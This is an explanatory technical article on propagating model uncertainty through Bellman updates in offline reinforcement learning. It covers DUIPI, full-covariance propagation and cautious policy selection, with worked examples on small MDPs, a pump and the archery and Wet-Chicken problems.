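# Propagating model uncertainty through Bellman updates to learn cautious policies from fixed data

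## Planning from fixed data with an uncertain model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, observes the state of a system, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state. It tries to find a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. In the textbook version, the agent learns by trial and error. This is often unacceptable with a power plant or a patient, so the agent has to learn from a record of what earlier controllers or doctors did. The common approach is to estimate a model of the system from the record and plan as though the model were true. Where the record contains little data, the model can be badly wrong, and the plan can fail on the real system.

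Uncertainty propagation is one way to make plans based on fixed data more cautious. It computes how much errors in the estimated model could change each action's long-run value, subtracts a penalty for that possible error, and selects actions whose value is still high.

### States, actions and values

The standard description of the system is a Markov decision process (MDP). A finite MDP consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the probability of each next state for every state-action pair, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* (Hans, 2014) gives a three-state example small enough to work through by hand. Hans numbers the actions, but names make them easier to follow.

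| State | Action | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | remain in state 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | leave | go to state 2 or 3, with equal probability | 0 |
| 2 | gamble | half the time, go to state 3 | 2 |
| 2 | gamble | half the time, remain in state 2 | −2.1 |
| 2 | return | go to state 1 | 0 |
| 3 | gamble or return | as in state 2, with 2 and 3 swapped | as in state 2 |

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. To compare policies, we need to reduce a stream of rewards to a single number. This is usually the discounted sum, which multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum from that state onward. With γ = 0.95, staying in state 1 forever has a value of 0.1 + 0.095 + 0.09025 + … = 0.1/0.05 = 2. A gamble has an average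 reward of (2 − 2.1)/2 = −0.05, so gambling forever has a value of −0.05/0.05 = −1.

The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected discounted return of taking that action once and then following a given policy. Algorithms find it by repeating the Bellman update, which recomputes the value of each state-action pair from the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

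P is the transition probability, R the reward, and V(s′) the current value of the next state. To find the best policy, one sets V(s′) to the largest Q-value available in s′. If all values start at zero, the Q-value of staying in state 1 is 0.1 after one sweep, 0.195 after two and about 0.285 after three, and it converges to 2. The Q-value of leaving converges to 1.805, the value of going out, coming straight back and then staying. In states 2 and 3, returning is worth 1.9 and gambling is worth 1.755. The best policy therefore stays in state 1 and never gambles.

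### Learning from a log

So far we have assumed that P and R are known. In the batch setting, which most recent work calls offline reinforcement learning, they are unknown. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes this setting as learning from a static dataset, with no further interaction with the environment. The policy that collected the data is called the behaviour policy, and the learner may not know it.

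The usual reason for restricting learning to fixed data is that mistakes can have serious consequences. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point to clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, where people are part of the environment. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient, and an untrained algorithm's early experiments can do harm. In industrial plants, as Hans notes, logs from previous controllers often exist already, while testing a poor new policy can damage the machine.

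The simplest way to get a model out of a log is to count. Hans and Udluft (2010), in *Uncertainty Propagation for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimate as

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{n_{s,a,s'}}{n_{s,a}}$$

where the denominator counts how often action *a* occurs in state *s*, and the numerator how often *s′* came next. The estimated reward of a transition is the average of the rewards in the log. Running Bellman updates on these estimates as if they were exact goes by the name of certainty equivalence.

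### Randomness and ignorance

The outcome of an action can be hard to predict because it is random or because there is too little data to know the probabilities. This section is about the second problem. A coin known to be fair is random, but its chance of heads is known. If a coin has been tossed only twice and landed heads both times, its chance of heads is also uncertain. The estimate from those tosses is 100 per cent, yet a fair coin gives the same result a quarter of the time. More tosses improve the estimate but don't make the coin less random. For a fair coin, the typical error in the estimated chance of heads is about 0.35 after two tosses, 0.05 after a hundred and 0.005 after ten thousand.

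Model uncertainty is ignorance of the true transition probabilities and rewards, which more data can reduce. Schneegass, Udluft and Martinetz, in *Uncertainty Propagation for Quality Assurance in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as not knowing which MDP in a set of possible ones is the real one. The environment's own randomness creates a separate risk, because even a policy based on perfect knowledge of the MDP can have a bad run. The two are linked, since a more random environment leaves more model uncertainty after the same number of observations. In a system known to be deterministic, one observation of a state-action pair is enough to determine its transition and reward.

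### Why the planner picks the lucky errors

Suppose the log of the three-state system records ten steps: three stays, two leaves (one to each of the other states), one return from state 2, one return from state 3, two gambles in state 3 (one won and one lost), and one gamble in state 2, which won. Counting gives the right probabilities and rewards for everything except the gamble in state 2, where it estimates a sure reward of 2 instead of the true average of −0.05. Planning on the log gives the following.

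| Choice | True Q-value, best policy | Q-value planned on the log |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | 2.00 | 11.74 |
| State 1, leave | 1.81 | 12.25 |
| State 2, gamble | 1.76 | 13.59 |
| State 2, return | 1.90 | 11.64 |
| State 3, gamble | 1.76 | 12.20 |
| State 3, return | 1.90 | 11.64 |

The planned policy leaves state 1 and gambles for ever. Its estimated value from state 1 is 12.25, but its true value is −0.95, which is worse than the true value of 2 for staying put. One wrong entry has inflated every number in the right-hand column because each sweep of updates spreads the error to the values of neighbouring states and back again.

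Suppose instead that the single gamble in state 2 had lost. Its estimated reward would be −2.1 instead of −0.05, an error of the same size in the other direction. But the planner would then avoid the gamble, stay in state 1 and arrive at the correct value of 2. Since both outcomes were equally likely, the estimated reward of the gamble is right on average, but the estimated value of state 1 averages about 7.1 instead of 2. The maximum in the Bellman update causes this overestimate because it selects actions that look better than they are and passes over those that look worse. Hans describes the resulting Q-values as positively biased.

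An agent that could still experiment would recover quickly from overestimating an action, since it would try the action again and observe the poor results. Many online algorithms even inflate the values of poorly known actions on purpose so that the agent tries them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the same optimism backfires with fixed data because no new experience corrects the inflated values before the policy is deployed.

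### The border phenomenon

In practice, logs cover states unevenly, which makes lucky errors likely. Schneegass and colleagues point out that industrial data come mostly from the region where the plant already runs well. A border of states that the log barely covers surrounds this region. Most of these states are bad, but some occasionally yield a high reward, and if the border is large enough, a few of these rewards will be in the data. They call this the "border-phenomenon" and built a toy archery problem to show it.

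The archery target is a grid of five by five squares. The archer starts each short practice episode with the arrowhead over the middle, moves it at random and sometimes shoots. Schneegass, Hans and Udluft give the chance of a hit in *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* as 0.5 from the central square, falling to 0.06 in the corners. Shots from the edge are rare in the log. If it held just one shot from each of the sixteen border squares, the probability of at least one hit among them would be about 95 per cent, given the published hit chances. A border square with a hit would then have an estimated hit rate of 1, twice the true rate of the centre, and an ordinary planner would send the archer there to shoot.

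Hans found that the performance of ordinary planning on this problem levels off and even dips as the log grows, because a longer log includes more border squares with only one or two shots each. The border estimates become accurate only with far more data. The share of cells on the border also grows with the number of dimensions, from 16 of 25 squares on the two-dimensional target to 544 of 625 cells in a four-dimensional state space divided into five parts along each axis.

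Hans and Udluft (2009), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation for Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, give a more general condition than a literal edge, namely states that are rare in the data but can yield a high reward. In their test problem, a canoeist earns more the closer the canoe gets to a waterfall. A few lucky observations near the drop are enough to make falling look improbable.

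### Subtracting the uncertainty

A cautious planner can compute a standard deviation for each Q-value to measure the uncertainty that remains given the fixed data. It then ranks actions by a lower confidence value, which is the Q-value minus ξ times the standard deviation, where ξ is the caution weight. A risky action that succeeded by luck the only time it was observed has a high Q-value but also a large standard deviation, so a large enough ξ removes its advantage.

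Hans shows the effect on the three-state problem with a different log of thirteen steps, by drawing 1,000 plausible models and evaluating the ordinary plan on each. In state 1, leaving averaged 1.23 and staying 1.21, with standard deviations above 5, so the difference was too small to be meaningful. With ξ = 1 applied during planning, the policy stayed in state 1, and the standard deviations fell to 0.56 for staying and 0.72 for leaving.

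Sampling a thousand models is slow, so in 2008 Daniel Schneegass and Steffen Udluft of Siemens, with Thomas Martinetz of the University of Lübeck, proposed computing the standard deviations directly, using the rule by which experimental scientists carry measurement errors through a formula. They had industrial uses in mind, such as gas turbines, where a controller has to split the fuel flow at each burner so that the machine delivers the required power with low emissions and little vibration. Operators traditionally set this from tables and experience. A learned policy could take more conditions into account and adapt as the turbine wears, but a company cannot ship a policy that might perform poorly, so Schneegass and colleagues presented the method as quality assurance. Robust MDPs, which plan for the worst model in a set of plausible ones, already existed, but Hans and Udluft considered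 the resulting policies often too conservative. In 2009 they introduced DUIPI ("diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration"), a variant of the 2008 method that needs much less computation. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses DUIPI, combining it with a safety filter that gives unsafe actions the minimum reward.

Uncertainty has to be propagated because a penalty based only on how well the log covers an action misses uncertainty about what happens after it. Suppose the ten-step log held a thousand uses of the leave action from state 1 instead of two, with the outcomes split evenly. Leave would then be among the best-measured actions in the model, with a reward that is always 0 and transition probabilities accurate to within a couple of percentage points. A penalty on its own uncertainty would be close to zero,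 and its planned value would still be 12.25, because all the uncertainty is one step later, in the lone gamble in state 2. In a longer chain of states, it could be ten steps later.

Subtracting a penalty in every Bellman update lets uncertainty about later states lower the values of earlier ones. Pessimistic value iteration, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* credits to Jin, Yang and Wang, works this way. But the penalties add up along the path, whereas independent errors partly cancel. Ten independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a combined standard deviation of about 3.2, not 10. Uncertainty propagation instead carries the variance from step to step and subtracts a penalty only when choosing an action.

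Actions also have to be chosen by the lower value during planning, so that the policy, the Q-values and their variances change together in each sweep. Hans and Udluft object that computing the standard deviations and choosing actions by the lower value only after ordinary planning has finished takes the uncertainty into account "only for one step". In the table above, the 11.74 for staying in state 1 is the value of staying once and then leaving to gamble, since every number in the column planned on the log assumes that policy. The safe value of staying for good, 2, appears nowhere in that column, so subtracting from the finished Q-values cannot properly assess that option.

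## Passing estimation error through the Bellman update

The probabilities and rewards in a Bellman update are estimates, so their errors carry over into the Q-value. To track these errors, Schneegass and colleagues apply error propagation, the rule laboratories use for measurement errors, in every sweep of planning.

### The rule for combining errors

Suppose we compute a quantity *f* from inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, each with a small error. To a first approximation, an error in one input shifts *f* by that error times the derivative of *f* with respect to the input. If the derivative is 10, an input that is off by 0.1 puts *f* off by 1. Adding up these shifts and taking the variance gives

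$$\mathrm{Var}(f)\approx\sum_i\Bigl(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigr)^2\mathrm{Var}(x_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j)$$

Cov is the covariance, the average product of two errors. It is positive if two estimates tend to be too high together, negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low, and zero if their errors are unrelated. If all the inputs are uncorrelated, the second sum is therefore zero. *Combining uncertainty components*, a reference page from NIST, the US measurement standards institute, calls this formula the law of propagation of uncertainty.

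Suppose a raffle ticket has an estimated 0.5 probability of winning, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prize is worth an estimated 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The ticket's estimated value is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The derivative of this value with respect to the probability is the prize, 10, and the derivative with respect to the prize is the probability, 0.5. If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance is 10² × 0.01 + 0.5² × 1 = 1.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.12. If the errors were perfectly correlated, their covariance would be 0.1, and the covariance term would add 2 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 to the variance, raising the standard deviation to 1.5. If they were perfectly negatively correlated, the standard deviation would fall to 0.5.

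The rule is approximate because it leaves out the extra effect of both inputs being off at once. If the probability is really 0.6 and the prize 11, the ticket is worth 6.6, a shift of 1.6, but adding the two separate shifts gives only 1.5.

With several outputs, the derivatives form a matrix D that has one row per output and one column per input. The inputs' covariance matrix holds their variances on its diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. The rule then becomes

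$$\mathrm{Cov}(f)\approx D\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,D^{\mathsf T}$$

A Bellman update sums over the possible next states, multiplying the probability of each by its reward plus its discounted value. Schneegass and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that this update is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the probabilities when the rewards and values are fixed, and linear in the rewards and values when the probabilities are fixed. Within one sweep, the approximation therefore omits only products of two errors. These products are small when the errors are small, but they can add up over many sweeps.

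### The uncertainty of a single estimate

Before we can propagate uncertainty, we need a variance for each estimated probability and reward, which we call its local uncertainty. The rest of the calculations use the example of a pump that is either running or stopped, with an hourly log covering fifteen steps. Five steps start with the pump running, and it keeps running in four and stops in one. Ten start with the pump stopped, and it restarts in one and stays stopped in nine. The recorded rewards for the four hours that begin and end with the pump running average 1, with a sample variance of 0.03. We know that every other hour earns nothing. There is only one action, so there is no policy to choose, and the discount factor is 0.9.

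For estimates that come from counting, Hans and Udluft use the frequentist variances

$$\sigma^2_{\hat P}(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(1-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)}{n_{s,a}-1},\qquad \sigma^2_{\hat R}(s,a,s')=\frac{\mathrm{var}(R)}{n_{s,a,s'}-1}$$

The running pump's chance of staying on is 0.8. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2/4 = 0.04, so its standard deviation is 0.2. The chance of stopping has the same variance. The two probabilities sum to 1, so when one is too high the other is too low by the same amount, and their covariance is −0.04. For the stopped pump, both variances are 0.9 × 0.1/9 = 0.01. The reward's variance is 0.03/3 = 0.01.

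These formulas fail when there are few observations, which is when cautious planning most depends on them. If an action led to the same state in both of its two trials, the estimated probability is 1 and its variance is 1 × 0/1 = 0. A risky action that succeeded twice by luck therefore appears certain to succeed, and no caution weight can penalise it. With a single trial, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Hans and Udluft warn that counting often underestimates the uncertainty when there are few observations.

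Their alternative is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the user believes about the unknown probabilities before seeing the log, and updates it with the counts. The convenient choice is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. Its parameters work like imaginary observations. The user grants each possible next state α observations in advance and then adds the real ones. With |S| states,

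$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\alpha+n_{s,a,s'}}{\alpha|S|+n_{s,a}},\qquad \sigma^2_{\hat P}(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(1-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)}{\alpha|S|+n_{s,a}+1}$$

The estimates now depend on α. Setting it to 0 reproduces the counting estimates with slightly lower variances, because the denominator is *n* + 1 instead of *n* − 1. It still produces false certainty after two identical outcomes. Setting α to 1 makes every possible list of probabilities equally plausible in advance, which in a large state space amounts to a strong belief that actions scatter the system everywhere.

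Hans and Udluft reject both settings for most applications and choose α = *m*/|S|, where *m* is the average number of next states that a state-action pair can reach. The imaginary observations then total *m*, regardless of the number of states. The user can estimate *m* from the log.

The table compares the settings for an action in a system of 100 states, with *m* = 4, when every trial so far has led to the same next state.

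| Prior | Estimate after 2 trials | Standard deviation | Estimate after 20 trials | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, or α = 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| α = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| α = *m*/\|S\| = 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.07 |

With α = 1, the model after two trials assigns 97 per cent of the probability to states that the action has never led to, and the small standard deviation makes this estimate look reliable. The observed state gets half of the probability only after 98 identical outcomes, compared with four when α = 0.04. The last row is also the only one whose standard deviation starts large and shrinks as evidence comes in, as a measure of ignorance should. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding* also used a Dirichlet version of DUIPI, because it performed better.

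Schneegass and colleagues require neither approach. They accept any meaningful covariance matrix for the probabilities and rewards, as long as the prior represents the user's belief. For instance, if neighbouring states behave alike, the user can give the estimates for those states a positive covariance.

### Carrying the whole covariance matrix

After one sweep, the Q-values are functions of the estimated probabilities and rewards. The next sweep multiplies these Q-values by the same probabilities again, so the factors in each product now have related errors, and the covariance terms in the rule matter. Full-covariance propagation keeps track of them by stacking all Q-values, probabilities and rewards into one long list and updating the covariance matrix *C* of the entire list. At the start, the Q-values are fixed numbers without any error:

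$$C^0=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&\mathrm{Cov}(P)&\mathrm{Cov}(P,R)\\0&\mathrm{Cov}(P,R)^{\mathsf T}&\mathrm{Cov}(R)\end{pmatrix}$$

Each sweep then applies the rule for combining errors to the whole list:

$$C^m=D\,C^{m-1}D^{\mathsf T},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}D_{QQ}&D_{QP}&D_{QR}\\0&I&0\\0&0&I\end{pmatrix}$$

The lower rows contain identity matrices *I* because a sweep leaves the estimated probabilities and rewards unchanged. The top row holds the derivatives of the new Q-values, in three blocks. For a policy that takes action *a′* in state *s′* with probability π(*a′*|*s′*), these derivatives are as follows.

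| Block | Derivative of the new Q(*s*,*a*) with respect to | Formula | Running pump, second sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_QQ, next value | the old Q(*s′*,*a′*) | γ π(*a′*\|*s′*) P(*s′*\|*s*,*a*) | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| D_QP, transition | P(*s′*\|*s*,*a*) | R(*s*,*a*,*s′*) + γV(*s′*) | 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72 |
| D_QR, reward | R(*s*,*a*,*s′*) | P(*s′*\|*s*,*a*) | 0.8 |

The last column takes "still running" as the next state and uses the running pump's value after one sweep, 0.8. In the formulas, an error in the next state's value is scaled by the probability of reaching that state and by the discount. An error in a transition probability matters more when the transition leads to more value, and an error in a reward matters in proportion to how often the system collects that reward.

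The pump example shows why the update must also propagate the covariances between Q-values and probabilities. Let *p* be the error in the pump's estimated chance of staying on and *r* the error in the reward. After the first sweep, the error in the running pump's Q-value is *p* + 0.8*r*. After the second, it is 1.72*p* + 0.8*r* from the new inputs plus 0.72 times the old error, or 2.44*p* + 1.376*r*. Its variance is 2.44² × 0.04 + 1.376² × 0.01 = 0.257, so the standard deviation is 0.51. The error *p* enters in both sweeps, and its two contributions add in full because they are the same error.

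### Where the iteration ends up

Schneegass and colleagues proved that these updates converge to a single pair of Q-values and covariance matrix. For a fixed policy, the argument has few steps. The ordinary Bellman updates don't depend on *C* at all, and they are known to converge. The derivatives depend only on the estimates and the current values, so D settles down as well. From then on, each sweep multiplies whatever covariance the Q-values already had by D_QQ on both sides. The entries in each row of D_QQ add up to γ, which is less than 1, so the old covariance fades away. Meanwhile, each sweep adds the same fresh contribution from the probabilities and rewards. Summing all these contributions, each passed on through a different number of sweeps, gives I + D_QQ + D_QQ² + … = (I − D_QQ)⁻¹, and the limit is

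$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q)=(I-D_{QQ})^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}D_{QP}&D_{QR}\end{pmatrix}\mathrm{Cov}\bigl((P,R)\bigr)\begin{pmatrix}D_{QP}&D_{QR}\end{pmatrix}^{\mathsf T}\bigl((I-D_{QQ})^{-1}\bigr)^{\mathsf T}$$

Only the covariances of the probabilities and rewards appear on the right-hand side, so the result doesn't depend on the starting Q-values. With a fixed policy and γ below 1, I − D_QQ always has an inverse, so the published theorem doesn't need its "almost surely" qualifier, which was included in case the inverse might not exist in exceptional cases. The theorem also covers ordinary planning with the maximum, but its proof requires Q-values that don't depend on their own uncertainty, so the theorem no longer applies once the planner picks actions by the lower confidence value.

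The closed form has a simple reading. The middle part is the covariance of the errors that a single step introduces. The inverse matrix counts how often each step occurs. For the pump it is

$$(I-D_{QQ})^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}5.14&4.86\\2.43&7.57\end{pmatrix}$$

Starting with the pump running, the discounted number of hours it spends running is 5.14, and the discounted number it spends stopped is 4.86. Each row adds up to 10, the discounted number of hours in an infinite future. The one-step errors have standard deviations of 0.59 for a running pump and 0.19 for a stopped one, and they are independent of each other. The value of the running pump is 4.11, and its standard deviation is therefore

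$$\sqrt{(5.14\times0.59)^2+(4.86\times0.19)^2}\approx3.2$$

The stopped pump has a value of 1.95, with a standard deviation of 2.06. The two values have a correlation of about 0.88 because both depend on the same few estimates. Schneegass and colleagues compute such correlations but don't use them to choose actions. They note that a guarantee covering several states at once would depend on these correlations.

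Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, derived a formula of the same shape by differentiating the Bellman equation instead of iterating. They proved that the errors of planned Q-values, multiplied by the square root of the number of observations, approach a normal distribution with this kind of covariance as that number grows. The result requires that each state have a single best action and that the behaviour policy keep visiting every state-action pair. (Their printed transition term lacks a factor of γ² that the differentiation produces.) They write that, for a fixed policy, their result essentially recovers one that Mannor and colleagues published in 2007, a year before the Siemens method. For a fixed policy, one could therefore compute the closed form by solving a system of linear equations. The iteration is useful because it allows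 the policy to change along the way.

But their result applies to large logs, and this one has only fifteen steps. If the pump's true chance of staying on is 1.0, one standard deviation above the estimate, the value of the running pump is 10. If it is 0.6, the value is 2.07. These are shifts of +5.9 and −2.0 from 4.11, whereas the first-order rule gives a shift of 3.0 in each direction. The rule gets the order of magnitude right here but misses the asymmetry completely. Later methods add second-order corrections.

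### Keeping only the variances

DUIPI drops every covariance and keeps one variance per state-action pair. Hans and Udluft apply the rule without its covariance sum to the Bellman update, squaring each derivative, multiplying it by the variance of its input, and adding the products. The derivatives come from the three blocks above, so the variance after sweep *m* has three terms.

$$\begin{aligned}\bigl(\sigma Q^m(s,a)\bigr)^2=\;&\sum_{s'}\bigl(\gamma\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)^2\bigl(\sigma V^{m-1}(s')\bigr)^2\\+&\sum_{s'}\bigl(\hat R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{m-1}(s')\bigr)^2\,\sigma^2_{\hat P}(s'\mid s,a)\\+&\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)^2\,\sigma^2_{\hat R}(s,a,s')\end{aligned}$$

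The top line passes on uncertainty about the values of the next states, the middle line adds uncertainty about where the action leads, and the bottom line adds uncertainty about its reward. Only the top line contains variances from the previous sweep, so it is through this line that a poorly known state can lower the ranking of an action several steps before it.

The top line needs a variance for the value of a state. That value is an average of Q-values, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, so the same rule gives

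$$V^m(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^m(s,a),\qquad \bigl(\sigma V^m(s)\bigr)^2=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^2\bigl(\sigma Q^m(s,a)\bigr)^2$$

If the policy always takes the same action in a state, the state has that action's Q-value and variance. All Q-values and variances start at zero, and both updates use the values from the previous sweep.

In the first sweep of the pump example, all next-state values are zero. The running pump has a Q-value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The transition term of its variance is 1² × 0.04 = 0.04 and the reward term is 0.8² × 0.01 = 0.0064, for a total of 0.0464. The stopped pump's Q-value and both variance terms are zero, because none of its transitions gives a reward and the next-state values are still zero.

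In the second sweep, the running pump's Q-value is 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 1.376. In its variance, the next-value term is (0.9 × 0.8)² × 0.0464 = 0.0241, and the reward term is still 0.0064. The transition term has grown to 1.72² × 0.04 = 0.1183 because the value of staying on now includes a further hour of earnings. The stopped pump's Q-value is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072, and it now has a variance too. Uncertainty about the running pump's value contributes (0.9 × 0.1)² × 0.0464 = 0.0004, and uncertainty about the chance of a restart contributes (0.9 × 0.8)² × 0.01 = 0.0052.

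| | Running, sweep 1 | Stopped, sweep 1 | Running, sweep 2 | Stopped, sweep 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 0.800 | 0 | 1.376 | 0.072 |
| Next-value term | 0 | 0 | 0.0241 | 0.0004 |
| Transition term | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.1183 | 0.0052 |
| Reward term | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.0064 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.0464 | 0 | 0.1488 | 0.0056 |
| Standard deviation | 0.215 | 0 | 0.386 | 0.075 |

With further sweeps, the Q-values converge to 4.11 and 1.95, exactly as in ordinary planning, and the standard deviations converge to 1.46 and 0.73. Full-covariance propagation gave standard deviations of 3.20 and 2.06, so dropping the covariances cuts the running pump's standard deviation by more than half. The difference already appears in the second sweep, where the standard deviation is 0.39 without the covariances and 0.51 with them.

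The 2009 paper is the better source for the formulas when implementing DUIPI. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) omits the squares on the transition and reward derivatives, and wrongly squares the policy's action probabilities inside the next state's value. Checking the units reveals the missing square in the transition term. If rewards are in euros, a variance of values must be in squared euros, but R + γV times the variance of a probability is in euros. Without the square, the term is also negative when R + γV is negative, which is impossible for a variance. In the pump's second sweep, omitting the square changes the term from 0.118 to 0.069. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* includes all the squares and agrees with the 2009 version.

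### What the two methods cost

An ordinary Bellman sweep takes on the order of |S|²|A| operations, where |A| is the number of actions, because each of the |S||A| state-action pairs sums over |S| possible next states. DUIPI does only a few more multiplications for each next state, so it takes the same order of operations. For the covariance update, Schneegass and colleagues give a time complexity between (|S||A|)² log(|S||A|) and (|S||A|)^2.376. The upper exponent comes from the fastest matrix multiplication algorithm known at the time.

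Hans and Udluft timed how long both methods took to compute a complete policy for Wet-Chicken, the problem with the canoeist and the waterfall. They used one core of an Intel Core 2 Quad Q9550 desktop processor.

| River grid | States | Full covariance | DUIPI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 5.61 s | 0.002 s | about 2,800 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | about 1,100 s | 0.034 s | about 32,000 |
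| 20 × 20 | 400 | did not run | 1.61 s | – |

When the number of states quadrupled, the full method's running time rose from under six seconds to about eighteen minutes, a factor of almost 200. DUIPI slowed down by a factor of 17, close to the 16 that quadratic growth predicts, and then by a factor of 47 on the largest grid. The measured gap is much wider than the formulas suggest. According to the formulas, a covariance update for 100 states and five actions should take roughly 30 to 50 times as much computation as an ordinary sweep.

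Hans and Udluft say the full method could not run on the 20 × 20 grid because of computing time and memory. Memory was probably part of the problem because the covariance matrix has to relate every Q-value to every probability and reward. The grid has 2,000 Q-values, 800,000 probabilities and as many rewards, so these blocks alone have 3.2 billion entries, or about 26 gigabytes if stored in full.

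The difference in running time is tolerable on tiny problems. In their 2010 chapter, Schneegass and colleagues recomputed the policy after each of 5,000 steps in RiverSwim, a test problem with six states and two actions. The full method took 7 minutes and DUIPI took 14 seconds. They put the full method's practical limit at a few hundred states, though it can handle more if each action leads to only a few next states, because most of the matrix is then zero. This made the method feasible for their gas turbine model, which had up to 1,296 states.

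DUIPI can handle much larger problems. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* ran it on a simplified Pacman game with 117,649 states and four actions, using a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. A covariance matrix for the Q-values alone would have about 220 billion entries and take up about 1.8 terabytes. DUIPI stores only the 470,596 variances, which fit in four megabytes.

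## Choosing actions by value minus weighted uncertainty

With a standard deviation for every Q-value, a cautious planner can rank actions by their lower confidence values:

$$Q_\xi(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\xi\,\sigma Q(s,a)$$

When ξ = 0, the planner ranks actions as in ordinary planning. Q and σ both depend on what the agent does afterwards, so the planner must specify which policy they describe.

Schneegass and colleagues require Q and σ to describe the policy that the ranking produces. They look for the policy whose own Q and σ give the highest lower confidence values, and call it certain-optimal. The certain-optimal policy can differ for each ξ.

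### Why one subtraction at the end is not enough

As the ten-step log showed, subtracting ξσ only once, after ordinary planning, leaves out the values of safer policies, so it can rule out a good option. For example, an agent might choose between two doors, with ξ = 2 and no discounting. The left door gives a certain reward of 5. The right door leads to a room where the agent can take a certain reward of 8 or play a machine with an estimated reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.

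Ordinary planning chooses the machine, so the right door gets a Q-value of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. Its lower value is 2, so the agent opens the left door for 5. But inside the room, the agent would use the same subtraction and take the sure 8, because the machine's lower value is 2. It therefore rejects the right door because of the uncertainty in a gamble it would never take.

Even when the shortcut finds a good policy, it can misstate that policy's value. On the thirteen-step log of the three-state problem, subtracting one standard deviation from Hans's figures for the ordinary plan gives −4.07 for staying in state 1 and −4.48 for leaving, and it favours returning in states 2 and 3. Hans found the same policy by subtracting throughout planning, but under that policy the uncertainty-adjusted value of staying is 0.43. A company that relied on the −4.07 might reject a fairly safe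 policy.

### Re-evaluating the cautious policy

The remedy, which Schneegass and colleagues call the joint iteration, is to choose actions by the lower value in every sweep and recompute everything for the resulting policy. In its simplest form, the planner first picks

$$\pi^m(s)=\arg\max_a\bigl[Q^m(s,a)-\xi\,\sigma Q^m(s,a)\bigr]$$

and then updates the Q-values as if the agent followed this policy from the next state on:

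$$Q^{m+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[\hat R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,Q^m\bigl(s',\pi^m(s')\bigr)\bigr]$$

The uncertainty update uses the same policy. The penalty affects only the choice of action, so if the iteration converges, Q is the final policy's expected return under the estimated model, and σ is the uncertainty of that return.

In the door example, the first sweep evaluates the sure 8 and the machine's payout, and the policy inside the room becomes taking the sure 8. The second sweep propagates this result to the right door, which now has a value of 8 with no uncertainty and scores higher than the left door.

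Hans also describes a version that samples models instead of propagating variances. It draws many plausible models and keeps a separate table of Q-values for each. In every sweep, the planner subtracts the weighted spread across the tables from their average and uses the result to pick one policy for all the models. It then updates each table under that policy. If each model followed its own best policy instead, the spread would mix the values of different policies and would not measure the uncertainty of any one of them.

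### Why the policy can switch back and forth

Ordinary planning always converges, but with a positive ξ the joint iteration may alternate between two actions forever. Schneegass and colleagues identified one cause in 2008. The policy repeats its current action, so that action's error counts again each time, which makes the action look more uncertain than its alternatives.

A player chooses between two identical slot machines, A and B. Each has an estimated payout of 1 per play with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors in the two estimates are independent. The discount factor is 0.9. Always playing A has a value of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, because A's error is multiplied by the discounted number of plays, which is 10. Playing B once and then returning to A is also worth 10, but its standard deviation is about 0.91, because B's error counts once and A's only nine times. With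 ξ = 1, subtracting the standard deviation gives 9.09 for B and 9.00 for A, so the policy switches to B. B's error then accumulates instead, and A looks better.

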